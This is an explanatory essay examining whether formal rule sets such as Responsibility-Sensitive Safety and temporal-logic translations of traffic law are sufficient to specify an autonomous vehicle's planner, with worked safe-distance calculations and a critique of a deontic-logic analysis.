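# Whether formal driving rules are enough to design an autonomous vehicle's controller

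## What formal driving rules say, and what it would mean for them to be enough

A formal driving rule set is a list of conditions, written in mathematics or logic, that an autonomous vehicle's motion must satisfy. Some conditions restate traffic law, and others put numbers on what the law leaves to a driver's judgement, such as how much room to leave behind the car in front. The best-known rule set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published in 2017. Engineers like such rules because a computer can check them while the car is moving and a mathematician can sometimes prove what follows from obeying them. Whether a car that obeys the rules drives acceptably is a separate question.

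The main argument for proving a self-driving car safe is that testing alone would take too much driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that on the road, a company would have to drive about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. According to Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019), once the model is proven correct, testing only has to confirm that the software matches it. The case for safety then depends on having the right rules rather than on the number of miles driven.

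### Where rules enter a driving system

An autonomous vehicle's software has three main parts. Sensing turns camera, radar and lidar signals into an estimate of where the road, the other vehicles and the pedestrians are. Planning decides what to do next and produces a trajectory, a list of timed future positions and speeds. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Driving rules apply mostly to planning. The safe-driving rules of RSS, for instance, concern whether the car's decisions would be safe if its hardware and software worked without error.

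An engineer can use a rule set as a filter on someone else's planner. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes one such arrangement, the simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks, does the ordinary driving. A decision module monitors the safety conditions and, when they are about to fail, switches to a simple baseline controller that only carries out a prescribed safe response. When the conditions hold again, the complex controller resumes. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a gentler filter, which sits between the planning and control modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It estimates how close a planned trajectory comes to breaking a rule and, if the margin is too small, alters the trajectory while trying to keep the change small.

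The more ambitious use is to treat the rules as the whole specification. The designer starts from the rules alone, and a controller counts as correct if all its trajectories satisfy them. Hasuo sees two obstacles to proving this for a real vehicle. Controllers contain machine learning and numerical optimisation, which are hard to prove correct, and the rules would have to cover a great many driving scenarios. A filter avoids both problems, because the proof concerns only the decision module and the baseline controller, and in a scenario that no rule covers, the complex controller drives as well as it can.

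Rules need to cover much more as a full specification than as a filter. With a filter, the planner handles comfort, courtesy and progress towards the destination, and the rules need only remove dangerous choices. In a full specification, whatever the rules leave out is optional. Mobileye clearly intended RSS as a filter. The 2017 paper describes its constraints as meant for extreme cases and builds a separate driving policy that is rewarded for comfort and for keeping near the desired speed. A finding that RSS fails as a full specification would therefore count against anyone who takes compliance as proof of good driving, but it would not refute Mobileye. Whether the rules are enough still matters for a filter, because once it intervenes, the car carries out the manoeuvre it prescribes.

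### What "sufficient" means

A run is one complete course of driving, together with everything other road users do during it. A run is compliant if the vehicle satisfies every rule throughout, whatever the outcome. A rule set is sufficient for a given range of roads and traffic if some controller can satisfy every rule throughout that range and every compliant run within it is acceptable.

Both halves of the definition are needed. Without the requirement that some controller can obey the rules, a self-contradictory rule set would pass, because it has no compliant runs and so all of its compliant runs are trivially acceptable. The definition requires every compliant run to be acceptable because a planner that searches for the best-scoring trajectory within the rules will find whatever they permit, including driving that nobody thought to forbid. "Acceptable" has to mean more than free of collisions,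 since people also expect a car to get somewhere and not to obstruct others on the way. Passengers, police officers and courts may well differ on how much more it means.

A rule set can fall short in three ways.

- **A compliant run is harmful.** The vehicle satisfies every rule and the result is still bad, because the rules do not exclude it.
- **No compliant run exists.** Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane. One rule keeps the car inside its lane markings, another requires it to make progress, and it cannot do both. The usual remedy is to rank the rules, for instance in a rulebook, so that the planner breaks the least important one.
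- **An assumption is false.** Every safety proof supposes something about other road users or the road surface, and when the supposition fails the proof no longer applies.

The last of these, a false assumption, allows a bad outcome that the proof had excluded, either a harmful run or a situation with no permitted move. It deserves separate treatment because the repair is different. An engineer who finds a harmful run that complies with the rules must change the rules, whereas one who finds a false assumption might keep the rules and change a number, or keep the car off icy roads.

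### The aims and rules of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is an attempt to define in formulas what reasonable care means on the road. It is meant to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Sound means that it agrees with how people interpret the law. Useful means that the car drives with some agility and neither confuses other drivers nor blocks traffic. Efficiently verifiable means that a developer can prove that a car implements it, with no danger that an innocent-looking action now leads to a culpable crash much later.

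The paper acknowledges that soundness and usefulness are in tension. It considers an interpretation on which a careful car must never affect anyone else, so it changes lanes only into a gap where no other driver would need to adjust. This is a valid reading of "careful", but in most societies a car that followed it would be stuck waiting and hold up the traffic behind it.

Five common-sense rules carry the content of RSS, each with a formal counterpart:

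1. Do not run into the car ahead. The following car must keep a safe distance, for which the formula appears below.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. There is a safe distance sideways as well, and its formula supposes that both cars drift towards each other for a moment before they correct.
3. Do not insist on right of way. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction, provided it has room to stop.
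4. Take care where the view is blocked. The car must allow for vehicles and people it cannot see, but it may assume that they keep within set speeds.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. An evasive manoeuvre qualifies only if it respects the car's duties towards everyone else.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, a definition that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses. Cars may therefore travel side by side on a motorway, even with no distance between them along the road. When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS prescribes a proper response that depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car brakes if it has come too near the one in front, and stops drifting if it was moving sideways towards its neighbour. Each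 car works out its duty to every other car separately, a principle known here as pairwise responsibility.

Under Hasuo's exact definition, a car complies if, at every moment, either the safety condition of some rule holds, or the car is carrying out that rule's proper response and began it while the condition still held. The condition may mention only present quantities, such as positions and speeds. The car can therefore answer a question about the future, whether there will be a crash, by measuring the present. This is a large part of the scheme's appeal to logicians.

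Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive from the rules that no collisions occur if all road users comply, a result they call "utopia". They also say that no set of rules can guarantee a car on the road will never be hit. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. Forbidding such positions, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Mobileye's goal is therefore narrower: the car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

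The paper describes a crash for which the rules hold neither party responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance. The leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that it had been hiding, and the follower, with a car beside it and no room to swerve, hits the stationary vehicle. The follower complied with the rules, since RSS allowed it to assume that the leader was keeping its own safe distance. The leader did not comply, but it was not in the crash. This may be a fair way to allocate blame, but as a specification for the follower's controller, the rules permit driving that leads to a collision.

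### The safe distance

Take a following car at speed v_r and a leading car at speed v_f in the same lane. RSS requires at least this gap between them:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if the expression is negative. Here ρ (rho) is the response time of the following car, in seconds, and a is the greatest acceleration it might apply during that time. After the response time it brakes at b_min or harder. The last symbol, b_max, belongs to the leading car and stands for the hardest braking that the follower has to allow for.

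The formula assumes a worst case in which the leader immediately brakes as hard as b_max permits, while the follower accelerates at rate a for the ρ seconds before it reacts. In that time the follower travels v_r·ρ metres from its initial speed and a further ½·a·ρ² from the acceleration, and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. A vehicle that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, which gives the third term. The fourth term is the leader's own stopping distance, which is subtracted because it gives the follower more room. The result is the initial gap that the follower would just use up by the time both cars stop.

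If the cars are apart at the start and end of the manoeuvre, they do not touch in between. The proof shows this by comparing their speeds. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, once the follower is the faster car it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the follower covers 10 m at its original speed, plus about 0.4 m through acceleration. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 m to stop, while the leader needs 25 m. The safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the follower were travelling at 10 m/s behind the same leader, the formula would give about −3 m, and the rule would require only that the cars not touch.

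Most of the 43 m comes from assuming that the leader brakes twice as hard as the follower. If the follower also brakes at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 14 m. *ScenePilot* (2026), which uses RSS to generate test scenarios, describes the distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version closer to the physical limits. The caution makes sense for deployment, since braking at the milder rate spares passengers an emergency stop. But the distance depends heavily on the chosen parameter values. Hasuo quotes sample values (0.3 s, 2, 4 and 8 m/s²) that give about 34 m at the same speed. Letting b_max grow without limit raises the original 43 m to 68 m, because it treats every car ahead as already stationary.

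These numbers are assumptions about how people drive and what their brakes can do, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. If the car in front brakes harder than b_max, the guarantee no longer holds. A higher b_max makes this less likely but also makes the driving more timid.

When the gap falls below d_min, the proper response begins. For the first ρ seconds, the follower may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below a. It must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must remain stopped.

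### Traffic law as a rule set

Legislation is the other main source of formal rules, but it has to be translated from words into logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides this translation into two steps. Codification recasts a sentence of law as a logical structure of conditions, consequences and exceptions, and concretisation gives its terms a definite meaning. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recounts how researchers defined that distance using court rulings and a German rule of thumb, which sets the distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 72 km/h this gives 36 m, which is fairly close to the distance RSS gives, though RSS derives it quite differently.

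Many translators of driving rules use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating conditions on measured quantities over time. It has the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if–then) and adds operators for time, mainly G for "always" and F for "eventually", each with an optional time window. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) gives a simple example, written here with the time window in braces: G{2–3 s}(v > 5). This formula is true at a given moment if the speed v stays above 5 from two to three seconds after that moment.

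STL also gives the margin by which a condition holds or fails. If the lowest speed in that interval is 7, the condition holds with a margin of 2; if it is 4, the margin is −1 and the condition fails. When a requirement has several parts joined by "and", its margin is the smallest of theirs. In planning, a search procedure can use the margin to work out which way to adjust a trajectory, which it can't do from a yes or no alone.

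Article 38(3) of the Chinese road traffic regulations, in English, prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, except that a vehicle turning right may pass if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun and colleagues put this into STL in two clauses. Write "near" for being less than 2 m from the stop line or the junction:

G( red and near and not turning right → F{0–3 s}(speed < 0.5) )

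G( red and near and turning right and no one with priority within 20 m → F{0–2 s}(speed > 0.5) )

Under this rule, whenever the light is red and the car is near the line and not turning right, its speed must drop below 0.5 m/s at some point in the next three seconds. Whenever the car is turning right and nobody with priority is close ahead, its speed must exceed 0.5 m/s at some point in the next two seconds.

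The translation changes the law in at least two ways. First, the article forbids passing the red light, but the first clause of the formula requires only that the car slow down soon after coming near it. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 10 m/s and begins to brake at 4 m/s² when it is 2 m from the line. It satisfies the clause because it is nearly at rest within two and a half seconds, but it stops about ten metres past the line, quite possibly among the crossing traffic. Another rule in the same set might forbid this, but the formula for red lights does not. Second, the formula's other clause turns a permission into a duty. The law lets a driver turn right on red, while the formula requires the car to start moving. STL has no operator for "may", so its users must either leave a permission out or turn it into an obligation. Sun and colleagues reasonably describe the constants as configurable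 and as a way to make the law less vague, but better constants would not restore the permission.

### Safety requirements and progress requirements

The two clauses also express different kinds of requirement, a distinction that affects every rule set. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains how computer scientists distinguish safety from progress. A safety requirement means that nothing bad may ever happen. For example, a vehicle must always stay at least d_min from an obstacle. A progress requirement, which logicians call a liveness property, means that something good must eventually happen, such as arriving or clearing a junction. Practical specifications commonly combine the two, for example by requiring the vehicle to reach the target within T seconds and remain in safe states throughout.

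A vehicle breaks a safety requirement at a definite moment, so a recording up to that moment proves the violation. But when a progress requirement has no deadline, no finite recording can prove that a vehicle has broken it, because the vehicle might still arrive later.

That makes "eventually" a risky word in a traffic rule. Virginia law tells drivers to pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle and to stay there until it has passed. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a method for translating legal text into temporal logic, turns this into a formula without time windows, which the paper presents as an illustration of the method's strengths. Roughly, the formula says that whenever an emergency vehicle approaches with lights and siren, the car must eventually be stopped at the roadside and remain so until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. A car that keeps driving in front of an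 ambulance until the ambulance turns off, then parks at the kerb an hour later, satisfies this formula, because it does eventually stop and by then the ambulance is no longer approaching. By the paper's own assessment, the method captured the necessary timing content in 83.9% of the sections of Virginia law that it evaluated. This example suggests that a formula can capture a law's timing in that sense and still allow what the law is meant to prevent.

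In STL, a designer can easily fix this by replacing "eventually" with "within ten seconds", but the vehicle may then be unable to meet the deadline. Adding the Chinese rule for turning right on red to RSS can cause this problem. Suppose a vehicle is waiting to turn and a stationary car without priority is just ahead of it. The traffic rule requires the vehicle to be moving within two seconds, and again within two seconds of every later stop. With the worked example's values, RSS forbids it to set off when the gap is shorter than about two-thirds of a metre. Once the vehicle has crept forward a little, the gap is that short and the vehicle can no longer satisfy both rules.

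## What follows logically from the RSS rules

A rule set can have consequences that it doesn't state. One way to find them is to translate the rules into a formal logic and work out what follows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did this for RSS in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and revised the translation a year later. Their main conclusion in both versions is that RSS lets a car help bring about a crash between two others. They formalise the rules as stated in English and leave out the equations of motion, because they want conclusions about the part of the planner that decides whether to turn or change lanes. That choice causes several of the difficulties they run into.

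### Duties that can be broken

Temporal logics such as STL describe what happens, and duties do not fit into them easily. The operator "always" cannot be read as "ought", because in temporal logic whatever is always true is true now. The duty to stay in lane would then imply that the car is in its lane, yet drivers break their duties. "The car ought to be in its lane and is not" would also be a contradiction, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the logic would be useless for working out what a driver should do after breaking a rule.

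Engineers rarely use temporal logic like this. They treat the formula as a requirement and check a run against it, and a violation makes the formula false. They still have to write any follow-up duty by hand as another rule, such as "if you are in the oncoming lane, return". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept that this can be done, but object that a human designer has to build in every such rule.

They want a logic that distinguishes four statements: the car will change lanes, it can, it sees to it that it does, and it ought to. A car that slides across the lane markings on a slippery patch will change lanes without having seen to it. They chose dominance act utilitarianism, a deontic logic (a logic of what an agent ought to do and may do) that the philosopher John Horty set out in 2001.

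### A small tree of futures

The logic represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete path through it is one possible future. An action is the set of futures that are still possible once the agent has taken it. Most actions leave several futures open, because other people act too. The designer gives every future a number, called its value.

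Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the example of a car stuck behind a slower one on a two-lane road. The car can stay in its lane or pull out into the oncoming lane. The table adds an oncoming driver and illustrative values.

| What the car does | Oncoming driver keeps speed | Oncoming driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays behind the slower car | 4 | 2 |
| Pulls out, returns at once | 3 | 1 |
| Pulls out, lingers in the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 |

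At the first moment the car can either stay, which leaves two possible futures, or pull out, which leaves four. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. If the oncoming driver keeps speed, staying is worth 4 and pulling out at most 3. If the oncoming driver brakes, staying is worth 2 and pulling out at most 1. Staying therefore dominates pulling out, even though pulling out when the driver keeps speed can be worth more than staying when the driver brakes.

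A car "sees to it that" A if A is true in every future that its action leaves open. It does so deliberately if A is also false in some future that was open before it acted. If a car on ice will cross the line whatever it does, it trivially sees to it that it crosses, but not deliberately. A car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In the example, the only optimal action is to stay in the lane, so the car ought to stay in its lane.

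Suppose the car pulls out anyway. Only the futures in the lower two rows remain, and of these, returning at once dominates lingering. The car now ought to return to its lane. This new duty comes from the values, so no designer had to write a rule for the case.

The definition also creates less welcome duties, because anything that all the optimal futures have in common counts as obligatory, whether or not the designer was thinking of it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a limit on the motor's energy consumption, which may have had nothing to do with how the designer chose the values. Duties can also disappear before they are fulfilled. A car that ought to clear a junction eventually may not have that duty a moment later, even if it has not yet cleared the junction and still could. In the revised version of *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) give a counterexample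 to the principle that such duties persist. After a bad choice, the best remaining futures may be ones in which the duty is never fulfilled. They prove that the duty does carry over if the agent has acted optimally and could not have fulfilled it at once. A progress requirement in this form may therefore lapse as soon as the car has made one mistake.

### Not hitting the car ahead

The first RSS rule, "do not hit someone from behind", has two plausible translations. The first is that the car ought to ensure that it does not collide with the car ahead. The second is that it ought to ensure that it does not deliberately cause such a collision, a kind of duty logicians call refraining.

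The duties to prevent and to refrain differ once a collision is unavoidable, meaning that it happens in every future. No action then guarantees safety, so the duty to prevent the collision no longer holds. (In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas described it as a duty that stays in force and cannot be met. The 2021 account, on which it lapses, is correct by their definition of "ought".) The duty to refrain still holds, but the car satisfies it automatically, because nobody can deliberately bring about what will happen anyway.

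Neither duty requires the car to do anything at this point, such as braking to soften the impact, because both translations prescribe only an outcome, and that outcome is now out of reach. RSS itself prescribes a manoeuvre as the proper response, so the car must still brake whether or not that will be enough.

The duty to refrain has an advantage when the future is uncertain. Over a long horizon, almost no action guarantees that the car will avoid a collision, so the duty to prevent one almost never applies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a car can meet the duty to refrain by taking any optimal action that leaves a collision-free future possible. A faster low-level controller can then handle the rest.

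On its own, though, this duty is much too permissive. A car that follows two metres behind another at motorway speed does not guarantee a collision, because the leader might not brake. Once the leader has braked hard, the collision is unavoidable, so the follower can no longer cause it deliberately. The follower hits the car ahead without ever having broken the duty. The safe-distance formula would have forbidden it from following so closely from the start.

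The rule against reckless cut-ins becomes a duty to ensure that every cut-in is non-reckless, which restates the English sentence and leaves "reckless" undefined. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the rules on blocked views and evasive manoeuvres as too vague to formalise. The English sentences are too vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both rules mathematically, and the one on evasive manoeuvres is relevant to the main result.

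### Right of way and lane changes

The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" only forbids taking the right of way, so four cars at a crossroads can all obey it while waiting for one another indefinitely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noticed this when they tried to write the rule down, and they propose adding that some car must be given the right of way.

Their first attempt at the prohibition had another problem. It seems to imply that a skidding car ought to make everyone else yield, which is beyond its control. A car takes the right of way if it drives through the conflict area when not everyone else has yielded to it. Under the prohibition, each car ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or everyone else yields. Suppose a car skids on a wet road and so proceeds in every future. Every optimal action must still guarantee that the car does not proceed or that everyone else yields. Since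 the car always proceeds, every optimal action must guarantee that everyone else yields.

In response, they make two changes. Under the new prohibition, each car ought to ensure that it does not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way. They also add a group duty, under which the cars together ought to ensure that somebody is granted the right of way.

The group duty rules out the standstill in which everybody withholds the right of way, but it does not determine who should get it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the question of how a group's duty passes to its members for later work. The programmer of a single car therefore cannot tell from the group duty whether the car should go. A car that is granted the right of way is also not obliged to use it, so a standstill is still possible.

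The new prohibition does little to help the skidding car. "If it is not granted the way, it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "either it is granted the way or it does not proceed". Once the car is skidding and cannot stop, the old inference implies that it has a duty to be granted the way. But under the logic's own definition, a car ought to ensure something only if its optimal actions guarantee it, and a skidding car cannot guarantee that others yield. The prohibition is therefore not in force during the skid, and the absurd duty follows only if the rule is assumed to hold at every moment.

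A standstill is less of a risk under RSS than under the English sentence, because RSS assigns priority to routes, and a car on the priority route can drive normally while the other brakes. Where neither route has priority, however, both cars must brake when the distance between them becomes unsafe, and the definition doesn't specify which should go first.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a sixth rule, on lane changes, based on the RSS paper's warning that over-cautious lane changes block traffic. Their 2020 version obliges a car that wants to change lanes to refrain from deliberately waiting until it is given the right of way. In 2021 they changed this obligation to a permission not to wait.

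The 2020 obligation conflicts with the prohibition on taking the right of way. The prohibition requires the car to wait to be granted the way in every optimal action, while the obligation forbids it from waiting deliberately. Both can hold only if the car has no alternative to waiting, since the waiting is then not deliberate. To resolve the conflict, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claimed, without proof, that both duties hold if every optimal action contains some future in which the car proceeds without the right of way, provided that later optimal choices avoid that future. This fails by their own definition, because an action that contains such a future does not guarantee that the car obeys the prohibition. The 2021 version omits the claim.

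Treating assertiveness as a permission is also closer to the RSS paper, which calls over-cautious driving not useful but does not require anyone to push in. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that a car with permission to be assertive may still drive conservatively if its values favour that. In this logic, a car is permitted to do something if it has no duty to ensure the opposite.

Some of the conflict remains, however. With the prohibition in force, the car still waits in every optimal action, so it has no permission to do otherwise, except in a borderline case where the grant and the move coincide. This happens because the translation uses a single notion of being granted the way for both junctions and lane changes. Under RSS a car needs no such grant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a car without priority should be able to merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time, and that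 this will be crucial in dense traffic.

### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker, a program that determines whether a property holds by examining all the runs of a finite model. The model is a diagram of a controller's states and actions, with a weight on each transition and a way of combining weights into the value of a future. For example, if the weights are times to collision, the value of a future might be the shortest time in it. For each available action, the program finds the best and worst values that can follow. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst, treats the rest as optimal, and checks whether they all guarantee the property. This determines whether the controller has a given duty, but not whether it fulfils that duty.

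This test is coarser than the definition of dominance because it lumps together everything other drivers might do. In the overtaking example, staying in lane is worth between 2 and 4, and pulling out is worth between 0 and 3. These ranges overlap, so under the test both actions are optimal and the car has no duty to stay in lane.

They tried the program on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for merging onto and leaving an automated highway. If every car uses that controller, no collisions occur, and each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. The model also allows for reckless drivers who do not use the controller, so a collision is possible from almost every state.

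According to the model checker, the car can reach the highway, can get to the exit lane within four steps, and has at least one future without a collision. But it has no duty to avoid collisions forever, or even at the next step, unless it has already given up on entering the highway. It lacks this duty even on the condition that no collision ever occurs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that a car has a duty to ensure something only if it can guarantee it regardless of what others do. None of the car's actions guarantees the absence of a collision, so avoiding one is a task for the car and the others together. This does not count against the controller, and it is consistent with Mobileye's admission that no rules can ensure a car is never hit.

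The permission to be assertive holds only trivially in this model. The car waits in every possible future from the merging state, so it never waits deliberately and cannot have a duty to do so.

They then changed the model so that the car could refuse to yield, and would collide only if it refused while another driver was determined to press on. With a large weight on yielding, the car had a real duty to avoid a collision at the next step, but no permission to be assertive. When they changed the weights to make refusing to yield optimal, the car gained that permission but lost the duty. They found a similar problem when they treated the car as an ambulance that might need to leave the highway early. Once the weights made courteous cruising optimal, the ambulance lost its permission to take the early exit.

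This toy model has only a handful of states and includes none of RSS's distances, but it illustrates a practical difficulty. A designer cannot simply add a permission to a list of rules, because the weights that create it may remove a duty elsewhere. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas would like a program to adjust the weights until the controller has the duties its designer wants. They also suggest learning an agent's duties from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from what it does.

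### Crashes between other cars

Under pairwise responsibility, a car is responsible only for collisions between itself and another car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that drivers can be at fault for crashes they are not in. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car hits that second car. Another may dart across two lanes and startle a nearby driver into hitting someone else.

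They derive the objection within the logic. D(A) means "the car deliberately sees to it that A", and φ is a crash between two other cars that this car could facilitate.

1. D(φ) says that the car brings the crash about although it could have done otherwise. They read this as facilitating the crash.
2. D(not D(φ)) says that the car deliberately refrains from facilitating it.
3. D(not D(not D(φ))) says that the car refrains from refraining.
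4. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so the third formula is equivalent to D(φ).
5. RSS accepts that a car may refrain from refraining, because crashes between others are not its concern.
6. RSS therefore accepts that a car may facilitate the crash.

To check the equivalence, suppose the car can either brake, which guarantees the crash, or coast, which does not. If it coasts, it refrains from causing the crash, since it could have braked. The only way not to refrain is to brake. The same reasoning applies to more than two actions, because each action either guarantees the crash or does not. If all of them do, or none does, the car cannot choose whether to guarantee the crash, and both formulas are false.

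The equivalence between refraining from refraining and facilitating is sound, so if RSS accepts one, it accepts the other. But the argument still depends on whether RSS accepts either, and on whether D(φ) is a good account of facilitating.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas support their claim about RSS with two remarks from Mobileye's paper, but neither remark permits a car to facilitate an accident. In the first, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a car need only obey the strictest of the limits that its neighbours place on its acceleration, because that satisfies all the others. In the second, they extend this to roads that cross. Both remarks are about keeping the car's duties consistent and easy to compute. Elsewhere they say that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident, which on an ordinary reading rules out facilitating one.

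The formal definition in Mobileye's paper is narrower than this aim, since it makes a road user responsible for an accident only if that road user failed to carry out the proper response. The paper leaves open the question of facilitated crashes. When a leading car swerves around a hidden stationary vehicle and its follower hits that vehicle, the paper's only comment on the leading car is that "it is not clear if we can blame it".

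In this logic, a car is permitted to do whatever it has no duty to avoid. If the RSS rules were a complete list of the car's duties, it would therefore be permitted to do anything they don't forbid. But duties in this logic come from the values of futures. If a designer gave a very low value to futures in which other people crash, the car might have a duty not to facilitate those crashes, and this duty would not contradict RSS. RSS therefore does not forbid facilitation, but this does not amount to approval. A planner can take other people's crashes into account if RSS only filters its choices, but nothing would do so if RSS were the full specification.

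Suppose three cars are travelling in line at 20 m/s. Car A is autonomous and has an empty road ahead. Car B keeps its RSS distance behind A. Car C follows B at 15 m, and its driver copies B's actions one second late. For no good reason, A brakes at 4 m/s² for one second, holds the lower speed for a while, and then repeats this. B slows each time to match. Each time the cars brake, they slow by 4 m/s, and C's delay shortens the gap between B and C by 4 m. After three rounds of braking, all three cars are doing 8 m/s and the gap is 3 m. During the fourth, C hits B at a relative speed of nearly 3 m/s, or about 10 km/h.

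A complied with RSS throughout. It had no car in front of it and did not move sideways. When the car behind is too close, RSS requires the leading car to brake no harder than b_max, which was 8 m/s² in the earlier worked example. None of A's conditions involves the gap between B and C. So this is a compliant run with a harmful result, and the RSS definitions are enough to show that without any deontic logic.

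The deontic version of the argument has trouble with this case. D(φ) requires that A's braking guarantee the crash whatever the others do. But the logic also requires agents to choose independently, so no agent's action can remove another's options at the same moment. When A brakes, C's driver could still react sooner, brake harder or change lanes, so some futures without a crash remain possible. D(φ) is therefore false every time A brakes, which means that A never facilitates the crash under the proposed definition.

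Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid the difficulty by assuming that the car can facilitate the accident, and then interpreting D(φ) to mean that it does. But their examples concern a raised risk of an accident, while the operator applies only when the accident is certain. The repair has the same problem, since a new rule obliging A to refrain from D(φ) would not stop it from braking, for the same reason that the tailgater could satisfy a duty to refrain. The rule would have to refer to the braking itself or to risk, which this logic cannot measure.

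A defender of RSS would point out that C is at fault under the rules. With a response time of one second and the other sample values unchanged, C should have been about 63 m behind B instead of 15 m. More generally, the "utopia" result implies that a compliant car can contribute to a crash between others only if somebody else breaks the rules.

This answer works well when everybody complies, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that in real traffic not everybody does. They calculate that a car at 30 m/s needs about 45 m to stop even when it brakes at 10 m/s², and observe that highway drivers commonly follow much more closely than that. With the sample values, RSS would require about 83 m at that speed. An autonomous car will therefore often have drivers like C somewhere behind it.

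Including the rule on evasive manoeuvres, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set aside as too vague, would not have changed the result. As formally defined, the rule applies only when the car is itself in a dangerous situation with another car that has failed to respond properly, and B responded properly to A. A duty to avoid accidents in the plain-English sense is broader, and could well oblige A not to brake. Sogokon and colleagues report a related criticism, that RSS is about not causing accidents rather than avoiding them altogether. Car A shows that RSS can also fail to prevent a car from causing an accident, at least if provoking an accident counts as causing it.

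Extending a car's duties to the traffic behind it can create conflicts, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows. If the rules also required a car to speed up a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, a car caught between that vehicle and one braking ahead would have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and needs a different method of proof.

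A milder rule, that a car should brake no harder than the road ahead requires, would avoid this conflict because it allows any braking that RSS requires. It would stop car A without the car having to measure the gap between B and C, but it would not stop the driver who darts across two lanes. Someone would also have to define what the road ahead requires, which takes much the same judgement about reasonable care that RSS was meant to replace with formulas.

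## When the assumptions behind a safe distance are false

The crash between cars B and C depended on a driver following too closely. A car can also hit the one in front while keeping the distance RSS requires, because the safe-distance formula relies on braking figures that may be wrong at the time. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out what changes those figures and by how much. They were not hostile to RSS, since Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported the research and employed Weast. They confirm the formula for common situations, then look for conditions in which its inputs are wrong.

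### When the follower has less grip

In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the 43 m gap was calculated for a follower that can brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, which leaves the follower 68 m before it reaches the leader's bumper. A follower that can brake at only 2 m/s² travels about 10 m of this during its response time and brakes over the other 58 m, but it still hits the stopped leader at about 15 m/s (55 km/h). It would have needed a gap of about 101 m.

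This follower cannot obey RSS, even if its controller is designed to. The proper response requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, and its tyres cannot deliver that. Because the assumption is false, RSS permits no action that the vehicle can take.

A tyre's maximum braking force is the friction coefficient, μ, times the force pressing the tyre onto the road, which on level ground gives a maximum deceleration of about 9.8·μ m/s². *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet roads and 0.2 to 0.4 for ice. A leader braking at 8 m/s² therefore needs a dry road, while a follower braking a quarter as hard, at 2 m/s², corresponds to the slippery end of the range for ice.

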